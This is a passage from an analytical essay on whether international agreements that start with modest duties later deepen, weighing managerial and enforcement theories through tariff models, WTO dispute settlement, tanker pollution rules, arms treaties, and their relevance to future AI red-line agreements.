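# Starting with shallow international agreements and deepening them later

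## What starting shallow means, and why its defenders expect agreements to deepen

Many international treaties begin with modest duties, in the hope that the states that sign them will accept stricter ones later. In 1979, for example, a group of European and North American states signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which committed them in general terms to cooperate but set no limits on emissions. Six years later, some of them signed a protocol (a further treaty under the same convention) that required each party to cut its sulphur emissions, or the amount drifting across its borders, by at least 30 per cent. A government could meet its duties under the convention by sending scientists and diplomats to meetings, but to meet the protocol's target it had to make power companies and motorists emit less.

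*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993) cites this sequence as an example of a common strategy in environmental treaties. Scholars disagree about whether the first step helps bring about the second. Some expect states that take part in a modest agreement to learn, to trust one another and eventually to want a deeper one. Others expect an agreement to go only as deep as the states' incentives and the available penalties allow, so that a weak agreement stays weak unless one of those changes. The same dispute applies to artificial intelligence, where a first international agreement might consist of a few red lines, meaning agreed prohibitions on specific AI behaviours or uses.

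### Depth, compliance and enforcement

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) defines the depth of an agreement as the difference between what it requires of states and what they would have done without it. Depth therefore depends on a counterfactual, which has to be estimated. Suppose a treaty requires states to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. If one state's emissions would fall by 25 per cent anyway because its power companies are switching from coal to gas, the treaty has a depth of five percentage points for that state. For a neighbour whose emissions would have stayed level, the depth is thirty points. An agreement is shallow if it requires little or no change from what states would have done anyway, however important its subject.

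Nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from either conditions on the day of signing or a continuation of the earlier trend, and they admit that both methods are crude. In the example of the coal-burning state, the first method gives a depth of thirty points and the second gives five, so the choice of method can determine whether a treaty looks ambitious or empty.

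Compliance means doing what an agreement requires. It is a poor guide to depth, because members can comply fully with an agreement that achieves nothing. Chayes and Chayes point out that members of the international whaling convention kept fully to the quotas their commission set, and the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Legal form is also a poor guide to depth. *Towards a Workable and Effective Climate Regime*, a 2015 collection on climate policy, gives the example of the Helsinki Accords of 1975, a political agreement without legal force that arguably influenced governments more than comparable legal agreements did.

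Lawyers tend to think of enforcement as the formal penalties in a treaty. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, uses the word more widely, for any consequence that a state expects to suffer if it breaks the agreement, such as a withheld loan, exclusion from some other arrangement, or the other side going back on its own promises. If a government believes that exceeding a missile limit would lead its rival to exceed it too, the limit is enforced in this sense even if the treaty mentions no penalty. Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from this difference in definition. The wider sense is more useful here because a state deciding whether to cheat will consider every consequence it expects to suffer.

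A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and creates institutions but leaves specific limits to later protocols, as the 1979 air pollution convention did.

Two terms from game theory also matter here, because the case for starting shallow is much stronger in one of the situations they describe. In a prisoner's dilemma, all the players gain from joint restraint, but each gains still more by cheating while the others comply. Two countries that share an airshed are in this position if each wants clean air but would like the other to pay for it. In an assurance game, each state prefers restraint as long as it is confident that the others will restrain themselves. For example, two rivals may both want to scrap a weapon, but neither will be the only one without it. In a simple coordination problem, such as setting common rules for bank transfers or emergencies at sea, nobody gains by breaking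 the rules. Downs observes that young institutions, including the regional bodies ASEAN and APEC, often begin with statements of principle or negotiating forums that give members little incentive to defect. Good compliance at that stage is therefore weak evidence of how members will behave once their duties become burdensome.

### The managerial argument

Realists, long the dominant school in international relations, hold that states keep their treaties only while it suits them. Chayes and Chayes assume instead that states generally tend to do what they have agreed to do. They admit that neither view can be proved. Anyone who tried to count cases of compliance would have to decide, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Chayes and Chayes prefer their own assumption because it is more helpful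 to people who want treaties to work, whereas the realist one leads straight to military and economic sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

They do give reasons for finding it plausible. Governments have little time for analysis and cannot keep recalculating the merits of every treaty, so once a treaty is in force officials follow it as they follow other rules, and anyone who proposes an outright breach has to persuade the rest of the bureaucracy. States also help shape the treaties they sign, because no state can be bound without its consent and a long negotiation gives ministries and foreign governments repeated chances to adjust the text and reconsider what they want.

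Chayes and Chayes also point to a sense of obligation, which they illustrate with the 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that restricted defences against ballistic missiles. They argue that if the Soviet Union had built such a defence with no treaty in place, the United States would have made some matching military or political move, whereas building it in breach of the treaty would have provoked broad hostility and endangered cooperation for years. The example is persuasive, but that hostility counts as enforcement under the wide definition, so someone who believes in penalties could use the example just as well.

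Chayes and Chayes argue that states mostly intend to comply with agreements and seldom defy them deliberately. They cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who surveyed two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. They attribute other apparent violations to ambiguity, incapacity and time.

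Ambiguity arises because negotiators cannot foresee every case and sometimes leave the ones they do foresee unresolved. The missile defence treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the periphery of the national territory. Soviet engineers put some as far as four hundred kilometres from the border. Whether that counted as the periphery was debatable, and the United States did not object. The Soviet Union later built another radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border, and some observers thought the earlier silence had encouraged it. Chayes and Chayes concede that honest disagreement and deliberate evasion are often mixed, and this episode looks like a case of both.

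A government's capacity matters most when a treaty ultimately aims to change private conduct. Any government, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but it needs legislation, detailed regulations, technical judgement, competent officials and money to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. Rich states fall short too. United Nations inspectors found that Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, two countries that presumably had both the will and the means to control such exports.

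Time is the simplest of the three. The START agreement on strategic nuclear weapons gave its parties seven years to make their reductions, so anyone checking in the second year would have found two states far above the final limits but in full compliance.

Each cause has a remedy. Better procedures for settling disputes address ambiguity, and technical and financial assistance addresses incapacity. Transparency, meaning that states can see what the others are doing, gradually brings national policy into line with the agreed standard. Downs reports the same causes and remedies from *The New Sovereignty*, the 1995 book that extended the two lawyers' argument, and adds that they consider transparency especially important. It works partly by deterrence, because a state that expects others to discover its cheating expects to gain less from it, whether or not any sanction follows.

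In practice, governments combine these remedies in a long process of persuasion. They ask the suspected state to explain itself, examine the explanation, clarify the rule if it was unclear, and offer help if the state lacked the means to comply. When no excuse remains, the state must either comply or openly flout its obligation, and Chayes and Chayes think even powerful states find open defiance very uncomfortable. Their model case is the Krasnoyarsk radar. Soviet officials at first maintained that it tracked objects in space, but after years of argument they admitted the breach and agreed to remove it.

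But the United States had also set the outcome as a condition for progress on future arms control agreements. Other successes in the article also involved American pressure. Japan accepted a temporary halt to whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions, and it accepted a ban on ivory imports after American hints of similar sanctions. The managerial school makes a good case that formal penalties are rare, but its examples do not show that persuasion works without pressure.

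This theory of why states keep their promises also explains how agreements can deepen. A treaty meant to include nearly every state must accommodate those with little money or administrative skill. Chayes and Chayes write that the common solution is "to start with a low obligational ante" and raise the duties as experience grows. They reject the complaint that this yields only a lowest common denominator, since a loose agreement may be the beginning of more serious attention to the problem. Others have made stronger claims about deepening.

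### The transformational strategy

Some defenders go further and treat the agreement as a means of changing what its members want. Downs, who opposes this idea, calls them transformationalists, and counts among them the international lawyers Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope and the environmental lawyer Patrick Széll. They believe that states' preferences shift as they deliberate together and receive new information, and that each shift makes the next one easier, until the states favour duties they would have refused at the start. Downs draws four design rules from this literature.

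- Membership should be universal or nearly so. If participation changes preferences, then the states with the least interest in cooperating are the ones it is most useful to have inside.
- First duties should be soft, with few targets or timetables or none, so that joining costs a reluctant government almost nothing.
- Decisions should need near-unanimity. A hesitant state can then join without fear that a majority will raise its obligations later.
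- There should be no coercion. Members should handle failures through consultation and negotiation, which reassures states that are thinking of joining and keeps those already inside willing to share information about their own shortcomings.

The last rule applies even to vocabulary. Brunnée and Toope, as Downs quotes them, prefer the term "implementation" to "compliance" because they think talk of compliance turns a shared problem into a dispute. Downs also cites Széll in support of the related worry that an adversarial procedure drives states away from open discussion.

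A critic assembled this list. In their own article, *Environmental Security and Freshwater Resources*, Brunnée and Toope (1997) are more guarded about where the process leads. They think that members identify and promote common interests as a regime (the whole set of rules and institutions around an issue) develops. But they also write that a loose regime need not go on to produce binding law, that moving to binding law is not always desirable, and that a loose regime has value even if it never does so. Someone who holds this view would not call every agreement that stayed shallow a failure.

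Requiring near-unanimity encourages reluctant states to join because it lets them block stricter duties, so the strategy depends on their preferences changing. If their preferences don't change, the same rule will keep everyone else from deepening the agreement. Downs would avoid this with a sequential strategy, which starts with a few willing states and demanding, enforced duties, and admits other states later.

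### Five routes from shallow to deep

Defenders of starting shallow often mention trust, learning and momentum together. But at least five mechanisms are involved, and a treaty might trigger one without the others.

Trust is the most familiar reason to expect agreements to deepen. A government that sees others keep a small promise may risk making a larger one. Trust could be enough in an assurance game, where doubt about the others is the only obstacle to cooperation. It helps much less in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state still gains by cheating partners it fully trusts.

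Shared information works differently because it can change how a state sees the problem as well as how it sees the other members. Joint research may show that the damage is worse than governments had assumed, or that the remedy is cheaper. Brunnée and Toope argue that epistemic communities, transnational networks of experts who come to agree on a problem and advise their governments, contribute to this learning. They warn, though, that such networks do not form on every issue and that budget cuts can severely weaken them. Downs doubts that membership matters much here, arguing that relevant information eventually reaches non-members when the press and campaign groups are active.

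Changed preferences are central to the transformational strategy and the hardest of the five to demonstrate. Chayes and Chayes describe treaty-making at its best as a process in which governments' conceptions of the national interest evolve. But a government may also change its policy because the new policy has become cheap, and the two kinds of change can look identical from outside. For example, the Paris Commission, a European body concerned with marine pollution, banned oil-based drilling fluids in new oil and gas wells, and Downs attributes much of that decision to the development of water-based substitutes.

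An agreement can deepen as states gain administrative capacity, even if their preferences stay the same. A state may want to meet a strict limit from the start but lack the inspectors to do it. If the agreement pays for training and monitoring in its first years, the state can later accept duties it would have broken earlier.

An agreement can also create or strengthen domestic supporters. Some are the officials who negotiated it. The trade lawyer Robert Hudec, whom Chayes and Chayes quote, recalled that meetings of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade resembled a reunion of its drafters for most of the first decade, and that these drafters would have taken its failure personally. Others are campaign groups and firms that press their own government to comply. The political scientist Dai has studied this kind of domestic enforcement in regimes without formal enforcement provisions.

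Oil pollution from tankers shows how much such pressure can do. From 1954 the shipping states limited how much oil a tanker could discharge with its ballast water. They tightened the limits repeatedly, with modest results, because nobody could easily check what a captain did at sea. In 1978 they required separate ballast tanks on all new tankers, which cost operators more but was simple to inspect, and compliance came close to 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes connect the change to the growing strength of environmental groups within the member states and to the major oil companies, which abandoned their alliance with the shipping industry under pressure from environmentalists. The treaty body provided the forum, but much of the pressure came from domestic politics, and it is hard to say how much of that pressure the earlier, weaker rules had helped to create.

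### The opposing claim and four questions

In reply to the managerial school, Downs and colleagues argued that compliance is high and enforcement rare because most treaties require only modest departures from what states would have done anyway. Deeper agreements create larger temptations to cheat, and on this view states will not accept or keep them without stronger enforcement.

Defenders and critics of starting shallow can both cite treaties that grew stricter, so a list of such treaties doesn't show who is right. Asking four questions about each case comes closer to testing that, and the questions apply equally to agreements on sulphur, tariffs, landmines and AI.

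1. How far did the first agreement depart from the counterfactual? If the first duties were already demanding, the case is no evidence about shallow starts.
2. What deepened, and when? New members, stricter texts and changed conduct are separate achievements, and a treaty can gain the first two without the third.
3. What had changed beforehand? A cheaper technology, a scientific discovery or a new government may account for a stricter protocol that would otherwise be credited to the convention before it.
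4. Was enforcement added? The answer has to include trade threats and linked negotiations along with the penalties written into the text. Costly duties that states accepted and kept without any such addition would count in favour of the managerial school, and a regular pairing of deeper duties with new penalties would count against it.

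## The enforcement objection: the 1996 tariff model and the record of trade agreements

The managerial school's best evidence is that states mostly keep their treaties even though they are rarely punished for breaking them. Downs and colleagues accept this observation, but in their 1996 article they use a story about school orchestras to dispute the conclusion that enforcement matters little.

A member of a school board wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 per cent, and to fifteen in a rival district that has cut nothing. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either place, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But an orchestra that hardly rehearses will choose easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the music, she can't tell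 from her count what the cuts have done.

Governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect somebody to keep breaking, so the treaties that exist are weighted towards those that states find easy to keep. Social scientists call this a selection problem, and it means that high compliance has two possible explanations. States might keep almost any treaty, with or without penalties. Alternatively, they might keep the treaties they sign because those treaties demand little, and avoid demanding ones because they cannot or will not enforce them.

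Downs and colleagues do not claim to have proved that we live in the second world. They concede that their argument "fizzles" if prisoner's dilemmas are much rarer in important areas of regulation than game theorists assume. Nobody can check this directly because a government's true payoffs are very hard to measure.

### A model of two tariffs

If two countries each charge a 100 per cent tariff on the other's goods, as each would without a treaty, both would gain by cutting their tariffs by the same amount. But each government would gain more if only the other cut, because it would keep the political benefits of protecting its own producers. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the two countries face repeatedly because they trade every year. As Fearon recounts in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), theorists had already observed that repetition can sustain cooperation,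 because each state can make its own restraint conditional on the other's.

How much cooperation it can sustain depends on a comparison between one gain and a series of losses. Let u be what a government gains in each period when both sides keep the treaty, compared with having no treaty. Let t be what it gets in a period when it cheats and the other side does not. Cheating puts it ahead by t − u, once. The other side then abandons the treaty for n periods, both tariffs go back to 100 per cent, and the cheat loses u in each of those periods. Governments care less about later losses than about present gains, so the first loss counts for d times its full value, the second for d², and so on, where d is a discount factor below one. The treaty holds if, for both sides,

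t − u ≤ u(d + d² + … + dⁿ)

Downs and colleagues set d at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 per cent. The bracket then comes to 1.85 for a punishment of two periods, 3.5 for four and 7.6 for ten. It reaches its maximum of 19 if the punishment lasts for ever.

Invented numbers can illustrate the condition. Suppose a mild treaty is worth 10 per period to each government, and cheating would bring 25. The temptation is 15, and a two-period suspension of the treaty would take away 18.5, so threatening one is enough to deter cheating. Now suppose a more ambitious treaty is worth 30 per period, and cheating would bring 120. The temptation is 90, but a two-period suspension would take away only about 56, so the partner would have to threaten four periods. If cheating brought more than 600, no suspension would deter it, however long.

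In the example that Downs and colleagues work out, a treaty that cuts both tariffs by 5 per cent needs a punishment of two periods, and even endless punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than 37.19 per cent. These exact figures depend on payoffs chosen for illustration, so they matter less than the general pattern that deeper treaties need heavier punishments and that, beyond some depth, no punishment is enough.

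The pattern arises because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the tariff cuts deepen. Each government starts at the tariff it likes best, 100 per cent, so it loses almost nothing by giving up the first few points, while it gains immediately from the other side's cut. Each further point hurts more than the last. The approximation in the article's appendix implies that the extra gain from cheating grows with the square of the cut, so doubling the cut makes cheating four times as tempting. The gain from keeping the treaty at first grows only in proportion to the cut. A treaty with small enough cuts will therefore hold under a very mild threat, so its success is little evidence that a more ambitious one would hold.

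The punishment has to hurt the violator at least as much as cheating benefited it, regardless of the harm done to the victim, so answering a tariff with an equal tariff may be too weak or needlessly harsh. The punishment can also come from almost any area of policy. Downs and colleagues mention links between unrelated negotiations, such as those between Washington and Moscow when Henry Kissinger ran American foreign policy, and American laws that penalise other countries over fisheries and wildlife. Like most managerial writers, they suspect that the most effective arrangements are decentralised and do not need every member to act together.

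In the model, both governments know the payoffs from the start, and nothing that happens between them alters those payoffs. A 5 per cent treaty that both have kept for twenty years therefore leaves them under the same ceiling as before. Defenders of starting shallow reject this assumption, but the model still shows what a first agreement would have to change. Easier ways of complying reduce the temptation to cheat, as do domestic groups that punish their own government for cheating. A longer political horizon raises d, and raising d from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the loss from endless punishment from 4 to 19 times the gain from the treaty. Trust in the other side's good behaviour affects neither the temptation to cheat nor the loss from punishment.

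Downs and colleagues test the argument with two predictions that don't require measuring payoffs. If states avoid deep treaties because enforcement is lacking, most treaties without enforcement should be shallow. Violations, which are less distorted by selection than the treaties are, should also often be self-interested. Downs and colleagues think the best evidence comes from areas where the rules have tightened over time, because the penalties there should have grown too.

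### From the GATT to the WTO

Trade is their main example. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) set the rules for most world trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995. Its founding members exchanged real tariff cuts in 1947, so it did not start out purely shallow. It deepened through successive rounds of negotiation, while its formal enforcement was very weak. A panel of experts could hear a complaint, but either party could veto its recommendations and any retaliation. Panels were slow, and powerful states could easily obstruct them. The GATT's procedures led to sanctions only once in its history.

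Governments often broke the rules, and rarely for the reasons the managerial school emphasises. Downs and colleagues cite European subsidies for oilseed producers, American limits on sugar imports, Japanese restrictions on beef and citrus fruit, and Canadian restrictions on exports of unprocessed salmon and herring. Rich states with capable civil services adopted these measures because domestic producers wanted them. Some rules were ambiguous, but the GATT also let a member complain about any measure that deprived it of benefits it could reasonably expect, even if the measure broke no rule. Hardly anyone defended the European subsidies for wheat flour or pasta as a misunderstanding of what other members expected.

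Downs and colleagues think political leaders wanted the penalties to be weak. In a recession, or after a foreign competitor's technical breakthrough, an industry may offer a government so much support in return for protection that breaking the rules is worth the electoral damage. No leader knows when such a moment will come, but most expect one. They therefore prefer penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat at such moments. If Downs and colleagues are right, governments agreed to weak enforcement on purpose, and experience of working together would not by itself have led them to strengthen it.

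The Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO, deepened commitments and strengthened enforcement in one package. Members reduced many of the worst trade barriers and accepted rules on new subjects such as intellectual property. They also reversed the veto, so that a panel's report took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. The same rule applied to retaliation if the loser neither withdrew the measure at issue nor offered compensation. Members also set time limits to prevent the old delays. Downs and colleagues say the negotiating history shows that states would not have accepted the more demanding commitments without this protection against cheating. They see a similar pairing of deeper commitments and stronger enforcement in European integration.

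Pressure from outside the GATT helped bring about the change. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the American government retaliate against foreign trade practices on its own authority. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to the GATT, without waiting for GATT approval. Several trade scholars whom Downs and colleagues cite partly credit this pressure for the WTO's stronger procedures, because other states came to prefer a common system of penalties to an American one.

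The enforcement school would expect deeper obligations to be paired with stronger penalties, and the managerial school has no obvious explanation for why governments would adopt penalties they did not need. But the decades before 1995 are harder to reconcile with the enforcement view. Members cut tariffs a great deal while any loser could block a ruling, and Downs and colleagues themselves judge that the negotiating rounds did far more than the panels to reduce disputes and extend the rules. They have to answer that informal enforcement was already strong, which is plausible for tariffs. A country that loses sales abroad can raise its own tariffs against the country responsible, which is close to what happens in the model. It cannot so easily send pollution back to the country that emitted it, so the success of tariff cuts under weak formal enforcement may not carry over to treaties on the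 environment or AI.

### Trade rules since the appeals stopped

The WTO's enforcement has partly broken down since this argument was made, which provides a new test of the argument. Under the 1995 rules, a losing state may appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal. The United States blocked new appointments to the tribunal, complaining that it had exceeded its mandate, and since 2019 the tribunal has been unable to hear appeals. A state that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that nobody will decide, so in practice losing states have regained their veto.

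The tribunal looks unlikely to be restored soon. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that in November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies. The United States refused again. It has listed 56 occasions between 2000 and 2019 on which it believes the tribunal invented rights or obligations. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) of the reform talks, compiled by Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe, reports that members missed their 2024 deadline for restoring the system, and that a ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 produced no meaningful outcome on reform. Members broadly agree that they should keep deciding by consensus, a rule that lets one member keep the tribunal closed. Critics see the same danger in the near-unanimity favoured by the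 transformational strategy.

Some deep commitments have weakened as well. The United States raised tariffs widely in 2025. In its 2026 complaint, Brazil challenges additional American duties of 25 per cent on its products, with some exemptions, and a further 12.5 per cent over allegations of forced labour. Both duties rest on Section 301, the law that once helped persuade other countries to accept stronger common enforcement. The United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel. Even if Brazil wins, an appeal could leave the ruling without effect.

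Enforcement failed first and large departures from the rules followed, as Downs and colleagues would have predicted. But the United States was responsible for both, and the first need not have caused the second. A government that has come to value the trade bargain less will want higher tariffs and will also want to be rid of a tribunal that rules against them. In terms of the model, u for the United States may have fallen along with the punishment.

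Other members' behaviour gives the managerial school some support. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new disputes up to October 2026 despite the paralysis. Brazil's complaint is number 646 on the WTO's list, so members had brought about 590 cases in the organisation's first quarter-century, or about 24 a year, compared with about 8 a year since. Members use the system much less, but they have not abandoned it. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* (March 2026) adds that over two years members adopted panel reports in five disputes without appeal and settled eight more among themselves. The losers in those five disputes could have blocked the ruling without legal penalty and chose not to, though some of them may have had little at stake.

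Sixty-one members have gone further and joined the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, set up in 2020, in which they promise one another to take appeals to arbitration instead. They have restored enforcement among themselves without the United States, which broadly fits the sequential strategy. Yet more than twice as many members keep asking for the old tribunal. The arrangement's arbitrators had decided only two appeals by March 2026, so they have hardly faced a case in which a powerful loser badly wants to escape the ruling.

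### Oil tankers and fishing fleets

The managerial school's leading example is oil pollution from tankers, where compliance became nearly perfect once governments required separate ballast tanks in 1978. Downs and colleagues argue that this case supports the enforcement view instead.

Tankers discharged oil when they travelled without cargo. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, explains that after a delivery a captain would fill some cargo tanks with sea water as ballast and wash out the others. The water mixed with oil left on the tank walls, and the crew pumped the mixture into the sea before reaching the next port. About 0.4 per cent of a cargo clings to the tanks, which is 400 tons on an average voyage. Downs and colleagues, using figures from Mitchell's research, put discharges between 1954 and 1978 at roughly three to thirty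 times the legal limit.

Separate tanks kept the ballast water away from the oil but took up some cargo space. The managerial reading is that owners accepted this because violations had become easy to see, while the enforcement reading is that they did so because the new rules also brought much stronger penalties. Port authorities could turn away or detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, and each day of detention cost its operator about $20,000 in lost business, far more than the typical fine.

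Ronald Mitchell, the political scientist on whom both sides rely, points out in *Regime design matters* (1994) that the discharge rule and the equipment rule applied to the same countries over the same period, and that both gave shipping companies strong economic reasons to disobey. Differences between countries or decades therefore cannot explain why compliance was so much higher with the equipment rule. Mitchell attributes the gap to the design of the rules. But the equipment rule was both easier to inspect and riskier to break, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much each feature contributed. Inspection might have achieved little without the threat of detention, and the threat would not have worked if nobody could tell which ships complied.

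Another article from the same year suggests an explanation that neither side emphasises. In it, Mitchell (1994) describes rules that "coerced compliance by preventing most violations". A captain bound by a discharge limit is tempted to break it on every voyage, whereas an owner who has to install separate tanks decides once whether to comply, in front of shipbuilders and inspectors, and the ship then has little oily ballast to dump. Because the tank requirement removes most of the later temptation, penalties have less to deter.

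It is less clear that the weak rules of 1954 prepared the way for the strong ones. The 1954 rules were also not shallow on paper, since obeying them would have meant a real change in how captains behaved, but they were ineffective. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes almost forty years of regulation as a history of changing leadership, beginning with Britain, which had a fairly mild commitment to the issue and only moderate power to influence others. This suggests that the stronger rules came as much from a change in who was pressing for action, and how hard, as from lessons learned under the earlier treaty. Still, the treaty kept the subject on the agenda and may have made it easier to agree on a new approach when the pressure came.

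Fisheries are a clearer example for the enforcement school. Members of eleven international fisheries commissions frequently broke the catch limits, and the main violators were often developed states that could have monitored their fleets if they had thought it worthwhile. Each saw little reason to restrain its own fishermen while others were likely to ignore the rules. Conditions improved considerably after coastal states gained exclusive economic zones reaching 200 miles from shore, because this change in enforcement let each state police its own waters.

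The Mediterranean Action Plan, which admirers had presented as proof of what epistemic communities can achieve, gives less support to the idea that shared expertise deepens an agreement. Downs and colleagues say that its members reached consensus by dropping any meaningful restriction on dumping, that they provided no means of enforcing the minimal targets that remained, and that pollution then increased. This harsh verdict rests partly on a news report, but the mechanism they describe is a real danger for any agreement that starts shallow. The member states had an expert network and an institution but did not use either to accept serious duties.

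### Arms treaties that fit the theory badly

Arms control at first seems to support the selection argument, because the limits closely matched what the American and Soviet governments were already planning. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it had under construction. Both sides could add submarine-launched missiles and improve their existing weapons. The second agreement, SALT II, required real cuts in launchers and bombers, but it allowed the number of land-based missiles with several independently aimed warheads to rise by 40 per cent by 1985. Including the cruise missiles allowed on bombers, the total number of nuclear weapons could grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

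The Washington Naval Treaty, in force from 1923, shows what can happen when states accept deeper limits without effective enforcement. The treaty was very ambitious in restricting the size of warships, but its members widely violated it. The American aircraft carriers Lexington and Saratoga were closer to 36,000 tons than to the permitted 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser Atago and the Italian Gorizia exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent. Neither confusion about the rules nor a lack of administrative skill can explain all of these violations. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from acting on those it did know of or suspect, so more transparency would have helped only if someone had been willing to respond to violations.

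Three treaties from the end of the Cold War were deep by any ordinary measure but contained no formal penalties. The treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) eliminated a class of missiles in Europe, and the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) required drastic cuts in non-nuclear forces. START cut the strategic missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 per cent and their warheads by 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues say there is "no easy answer" to whether such treaties show that deep arms control can work without enforcement.

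They are inclined to count the treaties as genuine exceptions, since they never claimed that every deep agreement needs enforcement, but they also doubt that the treaties were as deep as they look. The usual estimate of what the Soviet Union would have done without the treaties extrapolates from the behaviour of a political system that no longer exists. They remark that nobody would measure NATO's achievements by comparing Germany's conduct in peacetime with its conduct during the war.

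The point about the counterfactual is fair, but it proves less than it seems to. States signed the INF treaty in December 1987, the CFE treaty in November 1990 and START in July 1991, while the Soviet Union still existed. Its leaders had changed course, and the arms treaties may have been part of how they did so. Downs and colleagues also set aside arms control after the fall of the Soviet bloc before looking for the best examples of steadily deepening cooperation. This leaves trade and European integration, where enforcement also grew. Including the arms treaties would have made the match between depth and enforcement look much looser.

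The treaties do not show that a shallow start works, either. Soviet politics changed between the 1972 freeze and the large reductions of 1991, and that change could have produced the cuts by itself. The earlier talks may still have left both sides with experienced negotiators and agreed ways of counting weapons. The treaties also had some enforcement under the wide definition, because either government could have responded to cheating by keeping or rebuilding its own forces.

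### What can move the ceiling

The 1996 article argues that changes in technology, relative prices, domestic politics and ideas have inspired more cooperation and better compliance than dispute settlement and enforcement combined, above all in trade. Such changes give states less reason to cheat, so a deeper treaty can then survive with little enforcement. Opponents sometimes take the article to mean that cooperation never gets deeper without penalties, which is close to the opposite of what it says about the past. Downs later repeated that enforcement is neither always essential nor always possible.

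They object that these forces are hard to use as policy. Nobody knows how to make a government care more about the distant future, or how to make a clean technology become cheap at the right moment. The forces can also push the other way. Writing in 1996, they thought the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons was weakening because such weapons had become relatively cheaper. Negotiators can at least choose enforcement. One way to get more enforcement is to admit only states that will seldom need to cheat, and let them set a high standard for themselves. They do not know whether states must sometimes choose between solving a problem and including everyone.

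The two schools therefore disagree less than their names suggest. Both accept that agreements can deepen when incentives change, but they differ over whether an early, modest agreement reliably causes such changes. Frischmann (2003), in *A Dynamic Institutional Theory of International Law*, criticises the model in which states repeat a fixed game. He argues that scientific discoveries and new technologies alter the payoffs during the game, and that governments know this when they sign. They therefore build institutions that can adjust commitments later without renegotiating the whole agreement. He also observes that many treaty bodies neither monitor nor punish, and that the standard model cannot explain why states create them.

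This is a good reason to have an institution in place early. If a substitute for a dangerous chemical becomes cheap, states that already meet every year can tighten their limits faster than states that must first negotiate a treaty. But on this account the institution mostly responds to outside changes. It can shorten the delay between a change in incentives and a stricter rule, and may have no effect if incentives never change. The dispute over the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which Downs and colleagues considered shallow, is largely about whether the institution did more than respond to such changes.

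### Combining help with penalties

Scholars of the managerial school recommend assistance for states that want to comply but cannot, while those of the enforcement school worry about states that could comply but would rather not. A government often can't tell which kind of state its treaty partner is. In the tariff model, even a modest violation brings punishment. If some violations are honest mistakes, that rule will regularly interrupt cooperation that both sides want.

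*Enforcement and capacity building in international cooperation* (Urpelainen 2010) models this uncertainty as a game between two states. A rich donor gives aid, and in return a poor recipient promises to carry out a policy. The recipient has limited administrative capacity, so it may fail even when it tries. When the policy seems to have failed, the donor cannot be sure whether the recipient disobeyed or made an error. The donor can also pay to improve the recipient's capacity, which makes errors rarer.

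Whether the donor wants to pay for building capacity depends on the penalty for an apparent failure. If both sides suspend cooperation for a while, the donor suffers too, because it loses the policy it was paying for. Honest errors then hurt both sides, so both prefer to build capacity. If the donor can instead demand compensation, the recipient bears the loss from errors, including innocent ones. The donor then has little reason to spend money on preventing them, and it builds capacity only when cooperation would otherwise be impossible.

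Urpelainen offers this as a possible explanation for why states often regard reciprocal suspension as legitimate even though it also harms the victim of the violation. The argument also qualifies the managerial advice to rely on assistance. In his model, donors help out of self-interest, and a penalty that spares the donor weakens that interest. Negotiators who expect a shallow agreement to deepen as poorer members gain capacity would need to consider who loses when a poorer member fails to comply, since a rich member that loses nothing has little reason to pay for the training.

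## Small first steps as tests of trust: models and laboratory experiments

In the tariff model, each government knows what the other would gain by cheating, but real governments often don't. One partner may have the preferences of an assurance game and keep its word as long as others do, while another has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma and hopes to exploit others' cooperation. Two states that both want restraint may fail to agree on it because each suspects the other of being an exploiter.

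In that situation, a small agreement can lead to a large one even if nobody's preferences change and nobody adds a penalty, because each side learns from the first agreement what kind of partner it has.

### An example with two steps

Suppose a full agreement is worth 10 to a state if its partner honours it and costs the state 30 if the partner betrays it. Staying out is worth nothing. If p is the chance that the partner is trustworthy, the average value of signing is

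10p − 30(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above 0.75. If p is 0.5, the state loses 10 on average by signing, so it should refuse, even though its partner may be sincere.

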